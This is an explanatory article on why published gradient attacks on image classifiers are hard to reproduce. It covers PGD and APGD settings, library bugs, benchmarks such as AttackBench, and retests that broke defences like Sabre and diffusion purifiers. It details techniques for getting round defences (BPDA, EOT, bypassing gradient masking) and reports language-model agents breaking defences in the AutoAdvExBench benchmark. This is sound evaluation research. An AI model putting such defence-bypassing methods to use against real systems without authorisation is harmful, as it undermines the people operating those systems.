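Gradient attacks on images ought to be fairly easy to reproduce, because the test images and many of the trained models are public, an attack is a short program, and several software libraries implement the common ones. A researcher can often repeat a published attack by calling a single function. But two libraries may use different default settings for an attack of the same name, or one may contain an error.

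### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues popularised in 2018, repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, a run goes as follows:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a step size α, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
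4. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the run has taken K steps.
6. Return the last image, or the best one found along the way.
7. If the attack uses restarts, run it again from other random points and count a success if any run succeeds.

Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line, with Π for the projection:

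xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)))

A paper that reports only "PGD at ε = 8/255" leaves out the starting point, the loss, the step size, the pixel range, the number of steps, which image the attack returns and the number of restarts. Any of these can change the success rate.

A detector with a single input shows how. Suppose it flags an input x when

z = 50(x − 0.6)² − 0.2

is above zero. The input x = 0.5 has z = 0.3, so the detector catches it. A budget of 0.2 allows any value from 0.3 to 0.7, and values between about 0.537 and 0.663 get through.

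With α = 0.2, PGD moves from 0.5 to 0.7, where z is again 0.3 but the slope has the opposite sign. The next step returns it to 0.5, and it alternates between the two points however many steps it takes. PGD succeeds on the first step with α = 0.05 but needs four steps with α = 0.01, so the smaller step size fails if K is 3.

With random starts, the attack can succeed despite the large step. A start within 0.063 of 0.6 already evades the detector, and a start within 0.063 of 0.4 evades it after one step. Together these starts cover 63% of the allowed range, so at least one of five independent starts would succeed more than 99% of the time, provided the code keeps the best point. Code that returns the last point would lose many of these successes, because the next step often jumps out of the gap.

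### What APGD adds

Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD (APGD) in 2020 so that users would not have to choose α. It begins with a large step, halves it whenever the loss stops improving, and resumes from the best point so far. In the example above, halving the step from 0.2 to 0.1 takes the attack from 0.5 to 0.6. APGD also has momentum, so each move includes part of the previous one.

The choice of loss also affects the success rate. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Image classifiers compute a score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities. If the scores are 8 for the correct class and 5 and 2 for two others, p is about 95%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answer, but it reduces the probability left for the wrong classes to about e⁻³⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic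 rounds to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero too, so the attack's steps don't change the image.

Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this by using the scores directly:

DLR = (score of the correct class − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The attack lowers this ratio until it drops below zero. In the example the ratio is (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 does not change it. APGD can run with either loss, so naming only APGD does not fully identify the attack. A targeted variant, usually called APGDt, targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

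Restarts make an attack more thorough but require more computation. Each step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the scores and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so one run of 100 steps takes about 200 passes, and five runs take about 1,000. If two researchers allow the same total number of passes, the one who uses restarts has to make each run shorter or try fewer budgets.

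### The DeepSec dispute

Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a platform for comparing 16 attacks and 13 defences, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that the platform contained incorrect implementations and that its results were misleading.

One of his examples was the fast gradient sign method, which has no step size, number of steps or random start to choose. Ling and colleagues reported that it made their undefended MNIST network misclassify 30.4% of images at ε = 0.3. That rate is low for this attack. Hummel and colleagues' small network misclassified over 98% at the same ε, although another network could be harder to fool.

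In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini described how he investigated the figure. He first ran DeepSec's published code, following its instructions. He then copied the network's parameters into TensorFlow to attack the copy with CleverHans, an established attack library. Finally, he saved the altered images and tested them on DeepSec's original network.

| Source of the altered images | Network tested | Misclassified |
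|---|---|---|
| DeepSec's code, as published | DeepSec's original | 30.4% |
| DeepSec's code, rerun by Carlini | DeepSec's original | 38.3% |
| CleverHans | TensorFlow copy | 61% |
| The same CleverHans images | DeepSec's original | 61% |

The first two rows show a failed reproduction, since the same code on the same network gave a different figure. Carlini ran the attack 100 times and found the gap statistically significant, but could not explain it. He considered the gap the smaller problem because both figures were too low.

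The third row alone doesn't rule out a faulty copy of the network. Carlini had checked that the copy and the original gave the same answers with the same confidence on every training and test image, but two networks can do so and still have different gradients, and a faulty copy might be easier to fool. Testing the saved images on the original network removes this possibility. The original misclassified 61% of them, so DeepSec's attack had failed to find images that fool it. The low rate came from the attack code or the way it was run, not from unusual robustness in the network.

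The comparison is fair only if the CleverHans images also stay within ε = 0.3. Errors in attack code can also inflate a success rate. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes attack code that was supposed to respect a budget of 8/255 but allowed changes of up to 160/255. If the images are saved, anyone can measure the changes and rerun the classifier without the attack code.

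Carlini could not identify the mistake in DeepSec's code. Shared libraries exist partly to prevent such mistakes. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* explains that a model can look robust only because someone tested it with a weak implementation of an attack.

The draft lists other obstacles to repeating DeepSec's results. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the paper gives ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, while the instructions with the code suggest 0.1 and 0.5. The paper does not give the number of iterations for any gradient attack. For another attack, the paper states a pixel range of −0.5 to 0.5, but the code uses 0 to 1.

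Some of the budgets were too large to be useful. Ling and colleagues used ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.6. Every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can turn any image into the same grey square, from which no classifier could recover the correct label.

DeepSec also reported accuracies that were calculated over different numbers of images for different attacks. Ling and colleagues altered images to fool an undefended network, then tested only the successful ones on defended networks. On CIFAR-10, a single-step attack called LLC succeeded on 134 of 1,000 images, while its iterative version, ILLC, succeeded on all 1,000. One defended network then classified 61.2% of the successful LLC images correctly and 83.7% of the ILLC images. ILLC therefore fooled the defended network on 163 images and LLC on about 52, even though the lower accuracy under LLC makes LLC look stronger.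 These counts are also an incomplete comparison, because the other 866 LLC images were never tested on the defended network.

### AttackBench and its optimality score

Carlini's critique dealt with a single platform. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared implementations on a much larger scale. The study collected 20 gradient attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and the original authors' code. The targets were five classifiers for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes, including one undefended model for each dataset. The study used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 random ImageNet images, so sampling error is small.

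AttackBench ran each implementation, nearly always with its default settings, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Once an attack reaches the limit, AttackBench returns the correct label and a zero gradient for every further query, so the attack can keep running but makes no more progress. AttackBench also saves the best adversarial example from the whole run, so it doesn't matter whether an implementation returns its best image or its last.

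AttackBench runs fixed-budget attacks such as PGD and APGD at up to ten budgets per image and uses the smallest budget that succeeds as the image's distance. Under ℓ∞, it starts at 1/255 and doubles the budget after each failure. If 4/255 fails and 8/255 succeeds, it tries 6/255 next and continues to halve the interval.

Cinà and colleagues then plot robust accuracy against the budget for each attack. They also plot the curve of an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest distance that any implementation found for each image. Let ρ be the classifier's clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero. The local optimality of an attack is

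(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that always matches the best distance scores 100%, and one that never succeeds below ε₀ scores 0%. Global optimality is the average over the classifiers.

Take five images and two attacks. The classifier already misclassifies the fifth image, so its distance is zero.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
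|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here ρ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 4, so ρε₀ = 3.2. The area under a curve equals the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The best curve has an area of (1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 0)/5 = 1.8. Attack A's area is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 0)/5 = 2.0, and attack B's is also 2.0, so both score (3.2 − 2.0)/(3.2 − 1.8), or about 86%.

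At a budget of 1, only attack A succeeds on any image that the classifier had classified correctly. At a budget of 2, attack A succeeds on two of these images and attack B on three, so a test at either budget alone would not have rated the attacks equal.

### How much the code matters

The table gives the average optimality under ℓ∞ for three attacks on the five CIFAR-10 models, calculated from the results Cinà and colleagues list for each model. A dash means they list no result.

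| Code | Fast gradient sign method | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | – | – | 97.5% |
| AdvLib | – | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| Foolbox | 62.9% | 91.2% | – |
| TorchAttacks | 62.9% | 89.4% | failed in batches |
| DeepRobust | 62.9% | 89.1% | – |
| ART | 62.9% | 88.2% | 77.5% |
| CleverHans | 62.9% | – | – |

Five libraries produce the same results for the fast gradient sign method, to one decimal place, on each of the five models. This makes DeepSec's low figure look even more like a coding error. PGD has more settings, and its scores span five points. The two highest-scoring APGD implementations are close to each other, but ART's is about 20 points below the original.

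The gap for APGD is much wider under ℓ₁. The original code scores 90.9% on CIFAR-10, and ART's scores 26%. Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART defaults to five random starts, while the original uses one. With one start, a run of 100 steps takes about 200 passes, so the search can try ten budgets within the limit. Five starts could take 1,000 passes per budget, so the search might reach the limit after two budgets. ART's APGD found adversarial examples for 98.8% of the images, but the changes were much larger than necessary.

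The 26% is therefore partly due to the query limit. Without a limit, ART can complete all five starts, but this takes more computing time. Restarts may not explain the whole gap. They use up passes under every distance, yet under ℓ₂ ART's APGD comes within about two points of the original on two of the five models. The original ℓ₁ code is a separate version of APGD that Croce and Hein designed for that distance, which could also contribute to the gap. Rerunning ART's code with a single start would help separate the two causes.

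On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues found a large gap between two implementations of APGD that do well on CIFAR-10. AdvLib's version scores 97% under ℓ∞ and 95.9% under ℓ₂, while the original code scores 39.1% and 36.2%. They point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original code ran with cross-entropy. The loss is a plausible cause, but they did not test it by changing only the loss. The ℓ₂ gap is also in some doubt, because their table of top attacks lists the original code as giving results similar to AdvLib's.

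### Programming errors

The extended version of *AttackBench* lists five faults that stop an attack from running properly:

- The original code for BB, an attack that starts from an already misclassified image, crashes if its starting points are not all misclassified.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes on a batch of images if one has a label equal to the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes under ℓ₁ because the code has no case for that distance.
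- JSMA in ART has no untargeted version.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes under ℓ₀ during the projection.

DeepSec's error was harder to detect than a crash because the program finished and returned a believable number. The APGD code in TorchAttacks has a similar problem. When it received images in batches, it made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 model was 5.2%, the model's ordinary error rate. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time, it ranked first under ℓ∞ along with the original and AdvLib versions, at 98.5%.

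Other implementations work correctly but use more queries than necessary. The original FAB code and ART's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. This only makes them slower when queries are unlimited, but AttackBench limits queries, so they can take fewer steps.

AttackBench's results contain an apparent error too. The TorchAttacks APGD code that computed no gradients has a local optimality of 66% on the undefended model under ℓ∞, when by definition it should be 0% because the attack changed nothing. The FAB code that crashes under ℓ₁ scores 61% on the same model, well above the 12% of ART's working APGD. Scores for implementations with very low success rates are therefore unreliable. The success rate at unlimited budget is a useful check, since any attack should reach 100% if it can change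 the image without limit.

### The ranking and its limits

The table shows the highest global optimality for each distance.

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ₁ | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ₂ | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt, 97.6% | APGDt, 99.2% |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks. APGD does well against them even though Croce and Hein designed it for fixed budgets. Cinà and colleagues note that none of the winners uses a fixed step size, which fits the one-input example, where a large fixed step bounced over the solution. The implementations at the top mostly come from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original authors.

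Some of AttackBench's developers also developed σ-zero, DDN and AdvLib. Others can check the results, because the code is public and the attacks ran with very few changes to their settings, but a comparison run by an independent team would be useful. These scores come from the 2025 conference paper, and the online ranking is meant to change as developers submit new attacks. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could tune an attack to the published models and images, or store the answers in its code. They suggest a hidden test set to catch this.

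The best curve is only an estimate, because all the attacks may miss smaller changes. In the five-image example, suppose someone submits a third attack with distances of 1, 1, 1 and 2 for the first four images. The best curve then reaches zero at ε₀ = 2. Attack A's score drops from 86% to 33% and attack B's drops to 0%, although neither attack has changed. An attack that scores 99.8% came very close to the best result of the implementations in the benchmark, but the true smallest changes could still be much smaller than the ones those implementations found.

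The ranking also depends on the limit of 2,000 passes. An attack that improves slowly might overtake the others if it were allowed 20,000. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally runs for 10,000 steps several times, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it to fit the limit. The benchmark covers only untargeted gradient attacks on image classifiers, and the ranking may not carry over to malware detectors or to attacks without gradients.

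An average over several models can hide an attack's failure on one of them. The original FAB code averages about 78% under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, but it scores above 95% on four models and 0.8% on the fifth. Cinà and colleagues included the fifth model because its defence disrupts gradients without making the model robust. A researcher who tested that model with FAB alone could easily conclude that the defence worked.

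## Defences retested: attacks that failed for the wrong reason

People who propose a defence normally attack it themselves and report how rarely they succeed. A low success rate may only mean that the attack followed a useless gradient, stopped after too few steps, used the wrong loss or contained a bug. In that case, a later team with a better attack will report a much higher rate against the same model.

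### A defence that only hides the gradient

A simple detector might take one input x between 0 and 1, compute z = 0.55 − x, and flag the input when z is above zero. A malicious file at x = 0.4 has z = 0.15, so the detector catches it. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can raise x to 0.6. The slope of z is −1 everywhere, so PGD increases x until it passes 0.55 and the file gets through.

Now suppose a developer adds a defence that rounds x to the nearest tenth before the detector uses it.

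| x | Rounded x | z | Slope of z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 | caught |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | caught |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 | caught |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | caught |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0 | gets through |

Rounding turns the graph of z into a staircase. PGD starts at 0.4, in the middle of a flat step where the slope is zero, so it never moves. The attack fails even though every x from 0.55 to 0.6 still fools the model, just as it did without the rounding. This is called gradient masking, because the defence makes the model's gradients useless to the attack without removing any adversarial examples.

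There are three ways to expose it. A random start lands on the last step of the rounding function one time in eight, so five starts succeed 49% of the time. An attacker who ignores gradients and tries 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 succeeds every time. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real rounding to compute z but treats its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. With a step size of 0.04, PGD then moves to 0.44, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.56, and gets through on the fourth update. The approximation works here because rounding barely changes x, but it can mislead the attack when a defence changes its input a lot.

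Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defence shifts or crops each image at random, the gradient from one run applies only to that run's shift or crop, so the attack's next step may undo its last. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random runs.

Too few steps can make even a model with good gradients look robust. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated a published test of an ensemble of networks with the original 10 steps of PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 48%. With 100 steps, it was 0%. An attack can also fail because it uses the wrong loss. Defensive distillation trains a network to produce such extreme scores that the cross-entropy gradient disappears. In the same study, APGD with cross-entropy left a distilled network with a robust accuracy of 99%, while APGD with the DLR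 loss reduced it to 0%.

Bugs can also make attacks fail, and they can be harder to notice. Sarkar and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 60.15% for their defence, but their code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the attack was working against a network that kept changing. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

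### Retests from 2017 to 2020

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner traced a group of failed attacks to what they called obfuscated gradients, and used BPDA and EOT to get round them. Talluri says they broke seven defences, while Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) say eight in *AutoAdvExBench*. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen with adaptive attacks, each designed for the defence under test. Pintor and colleagues point out that all thirteen had appeared after *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* set out guidelines for avoiding such evaluation mistakes.

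An adaptive attack takes time and skill to build. In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB and Square. Square uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed when gradients are useless. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. The RobustBench leaderboard runs AutoAttack on submitted models. It also flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks do, because the gradient attacks have more information and should do at least as well.

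These counts don't measure how often defences fail in general. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers rarely consider breaking one defence a contribution, so a typical paper presents a new kind of failure and the many defences that have it. Researchers would have less reason to include defences that resisted the attack. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, has held up much better. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues named it and its variants as the only defences, apart from certified ones, that had remained effective over time.

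### Sabre, version by version

Sabre, a defence that Diallo and Patras presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, filters an image and then passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. They reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini retested Sabre in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) and found that the success rate was low because of faults in the attack code.

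Some of the published numbers were already suspicious. Sabre had an accuracy of 92.66% at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn any image plain grey. On a speech-recognition task, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. PGD with 100 steps reduced accuracy less than a single step of the fast gradient sign method.

The table lists the four versions of the code that Diallo and Patras released and the one change Carlini made to attack each.

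| Version | Problem for the attack | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA hid a useful gradient | removed BPDA | 0% robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| 2 | rounding sloped the wrong way | added BPDA | 21% attack success on MNIST, 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| 3 | rounding had no slope | ignored the rounding during the attack | 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| 4 | PGD raised accuracy | reversed the direction of each step | 4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

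In the first version, the filter was already differentiable, so an attacker could compute its true gradient. The evaluation code nevertheless wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced the true gradient with a cruder one. BPDA helped in the staircase example because there was no useful gradient to lose, but here it weakened the attack. When Carlini changed the one line that applied BPDA, robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5% with the original 7 steps and to 0% with 100.

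By his account, Diallo and Patras accepted this result and revised the code. The second version rounded the pixel values first. Their paper had not mentioned any rounding, but they told him it had always been part of the defence and was too minor to describe. They had tried to write a rounding function with a usable slope, but by mistake it returns the rounded value minus a small multiple of the input, so it slopes slightly downwards between the jumps. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so even this tiny slope sends it the wrong way. In the one-input detector, subtracting 0.01x from the rounded value would make PGD move from 0.4 down to 0.2, although the adversarial examples are above 0.55.

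Adding BPDA corrected the gradient direction, but on MNIST the attack still succeeded only 21% of the time, because this version of Sabre rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. If the attacker raises a black pixel to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0, which does protect images that are already nearly black and white. But an earlier defence that used only this kind of rounding had held the attack success rate to 13%, so the rest of Sabre added no visible benefit. When Carlini rounded to tenths instead, the attack succeeded every time. His CIFAR-10 result was weaker evidence at this stage because he had to train the model himself.

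Diallo and Patras released their own CIFAR-10 model in late May 2024, along with about 300 lines of code changes. One of these lines rounded the filter's inputs to eight levels. The rounding made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD could not make progress and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini removed the line while computing the adversarial examples and restored it for the final test, where robust accuracy was 0%.

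The fourth version, from 4 June, had no rounding. Diallo and Patras told Carlini that this code matched their original experiments, though they had earlier told him that the rounding was necessary and that they had accidentally left it out of the first release. They reported 93% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 in their paper. Carlini ran the new code unmodified, got 100%, and concluded that it could not be the code behind the paper. He then made PGD step in the opposite direction, which reduced accuracy to 4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. He suggests possible reasons for the reversed gradients but did not test them.

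Only Carlini did the retesting here, and the account of the correspondence is his, but the changes are so small that anyone with the code can check them. He also sent Diallo and Patras the adversarial examples for the fourth version. They could have tested these without running his attack, but he reports that they were unwilling to.

Their written reply to the critique, which he prints in full, addresses the evaluation but not the later attacks on revised code. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several standard attacks for each image, and had left a purpose-built attack for future work. They had used BPDA to ensure that a gradient existed however the filter was implemented. They agreed that fooling images must exist in theory at ε = 0.5, but replied that a given attack might not find them. That is true, so the 92.66% accuracy at that setting is evidence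 of a weak attack rather than a robust classifier.

### Six warning signs in the attack itself

Carlini needed to read Sabre's code to find the errors. Pintor and colleagues wanted a check that needs less expertise, so they defined six indicators that a program can compute from an attack:

- The gradient is zero, or the program cannot compute it.
- The loss varies by more than 10% on average between the input and nearly identical ones.
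- The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later point that fails.
- The best loss was still improving in the last 10 steps, by at least 1% of its total range.
- The result fools the simplified model that supplied the gradients, but not the full defence.
- The attack fails even with an unlimited budget.

The first four problems have fairly standard remedies: BPDA, EOT, returning the best point found instead of the last, and taking more or larger steps. The last two usually require a new loss or a better approximation of the defence, which is hard to automate. The third problem was widespread when Pintor and colleagues examined the PGD code in CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and TorchAttacks, all of which returned the last point.

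The researchers reran the original attacks on seven defences, then fixed the problems the indicators had flagged. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images. The APGD columns give results for two of AutoAttack's four components, run without adapting them to the defences.

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
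| Defensive distillation | vanishing gradients | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | noisy gradients | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input changes | noisy gradients | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | steps too small | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
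| Deep neural rejection | steps too small | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

All seven original evaluations triggered at least one indicator, while two sound evaluations, of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, triggered none. The drops in accuracy are far too large to be sampling error, even with only 100 images. But six of the seven defences were in the study because other researchers had already shown that their evaluations were wrong, so the result is better evidence that the indicators recognize known faults than of how common those faults are. Nobody had previously questioned the evaluation of the seventh defence, deep neural rejection. Two sound evaluations are also too few to estimate how often the indicators raise false alarms.

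The row for defensive distillation is of limited use because Pintor and colleagues give ε for MNIST as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another, and at 0.5 a perfect attack would defeat any classifier. The comparison between the two losses is still valid because both attacks used the same ε.

APGD without adaptation was enough to break the ensemble, but JPEG compression and k-winners-take-all kept much of their apparent robustness against it. APGD could not compute gradients through the compression, so Pintor and colleagues had to attack the undefended network and test the resulting adversarial images on the defended one. A standard attack suite is therefore a useful minimum test, but a defence can still score well on it by masking gradients.

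Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six defences from recent papers, most listed on RobustBench. All six triggered the last indicator because APGD failed on between 2 and 10 of the 10 images checked, even with no limit on the change. They call these evaluations unreliable. This is weaker evidence than the table because they did not build better attacks, and an attack that gets stuck far from the original image can still miss few adversarial examples at ε = 8/255.

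### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack by giving it a problem that certainly has a solution. For each image, their test works as follows:

1. Generate slightly altered copies well inside the perturbation budget, and other copies exactly at its edge.
2. Keep all of the defended network except its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
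4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the original image.

Every copy at the edge is now an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack finds none of them, it is too weak for this network, and its failure on the real defence is not evidence of robustness. In the staircase example, the new detector would still receive rounded inputs, so plain PGD would again stay at 0.4 and fail. That failure would reveal the masking before anyone had found a way to bypass it.

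An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes, using about as many guesses as the attack has queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy. For defences that include a detector of altered images, they add a second version of the test in which the attack must trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector will tend to fail one of the two versions.

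Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed the test, which checks whether an attack can find a planted adversarial example. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, but the other two had not been broken before. The attack Sarkar and colleagues used to evaluate their defence found the planted example for only 4% of images. Yang and colleagues evaluated their detector with an attack that took no account of it, and that attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions of the test. An attack designed for the detector reduced its robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

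The two evaluations that passed were also wrong. In one, Sen and colleagues had used a working attack to move images away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack could push it towards the right answer. The test cannot detect this error because the modified network starts out correct on every image. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing meant little.

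The test can also reject attacks that work. Stronger attacks eventually broke all 13 defences, but four of those attacks failed the test. Failing the test shows that an attack could be better, but not how robust the defence is. Because every defence in the study was weak, the results don't show whether a good evaluation of a robust model would pass.

### Diffusion-based purification

More recent disputes concern diffusion-based purification, a defence that is unusually hard to attack properly. It tries to mask the attacker's change by adding random noise to the incoming image. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise a little at a time, then cleans up the image before it goes to an ordinary classifier. To get the true gradient, an attacker has to trace it back through possibly dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the noise is different every time.

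Some attackers avoided the memory problem by using BPDA and computing gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers alter clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression change them little, so BPDA works well. Diffusion purifiers make much larger structured changes, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what the purifier does. BPDA's failure against such a purifier is therefore poor evidence that the purifier works.

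*ADBM* (2024) judged earlier tests of DiffPure, a widely studied purifier, to be insufficient. It describes an attack that saves memory by recomputing intermediate results, which makes the full gradient feasible to compute. The attack also uses many steps and many random runs for expectation over transformation (EOT). *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers in a deterministic setting, without the randomness that usually hinders attacks. It concluded that purifiers are robust because of this randomness and have little ability to remove the attacker's change.

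Randomness also makes an attack's success rate harder to measure. Suppose an altered image gets past a purifier in 20% of random runs. A test with one run per image would record a robust accuracy of about 80% on such images. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times would get through at least once 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. A majority vote over many runs should solve this particular problem.

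Kassis and colleagues (2025) corrected both the gradients and the sampling. Talluri reports that the robustness of diffusion purifiers then collapsed, with or without a majority vote, and that another team confirmed the findings with a separate tool called DiffHammer. *TARO* (2026) also ran one of Kassis and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10, which reduced the robust accuracy of two standard purification methods, one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure, to 0.0%.

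That attack makes smooth, broad changes that a denoiser tends to leave alone, and limits them with a measure of how similar two images look to people rather than an ℓₚ budget. The 0.0% is therefore not comparable with a robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier and reports that it remains substantially more robust under the same attack. Given how similar claims have fared, this one needs to be tested by an independent team with an adaptive attack.

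### Can the old defences still run, and can AI agents break them?

Carlini and colleagues built their benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, to test whether language models can break defences on their own. To find working defences to include, they narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 that proposed a defence, had public code and differed enough from one another. After spending a few hours on each, they could run the code from only 46 of the 211, or 22%. The usual obstacles were outdated libraries and missing instructions for installing the software or training the model.

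This is about half the rate at which Olszewski and colleagues got security artifacts to run, but the two teams chose their papers differently and may have tried for different lengths of time. Carlini and colleagues stress that they are not calling the other 165 papers wrong. Still, a defence that will not run is hard to retest, so its published robust accuracy tends to remain unchallenged.

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers contain several defences and some defences have several versions. For comparison, the benchmark also includes 24 defences that Carlini and Kurakin had rewritten as clear, simple code for a self-study course. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. The perturbation budgets are the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST.

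In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. Its progress shows where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a usable gradient | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 13 |
| PGD | 11 |

The largest group of failures occurred before any attack began. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, largely because they kept calling functions that this old version lacks. Masked gradients caused some of the later failures. In one case the agent wrote its own gradient for a component that had none, but that gradient was unrelated to the direction of an adversarial example. When masking made PGD fail, the agent never worked out how to fix it.

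The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has newer results, in which Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the course exercises. The best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Much stronger models have appeared since mid-2025, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. A successful attack in the benchmark does not settle whether the defence works, because Carlini and colleagues may have used a simplified version or poor settings for some defences. If agents become reliable at this task, reviewers could use them to attack every new defence before publication.

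### The objection that the rules favour the attacker

The retesters could read the model and its code, and could keep changing the attack until it worked. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research argue that such rules are too generous to attackers and too strict for defenders. They say the rules reward attacks with little relevance to real systems, require new defences to be nearly perfect, and have held back progress on defence. One rule they criticise is the assumption that an attacker can bypass any protection not built into the model itself. Under this assumption, for instance, a company would get no credit for limiting how often each user can query its system.

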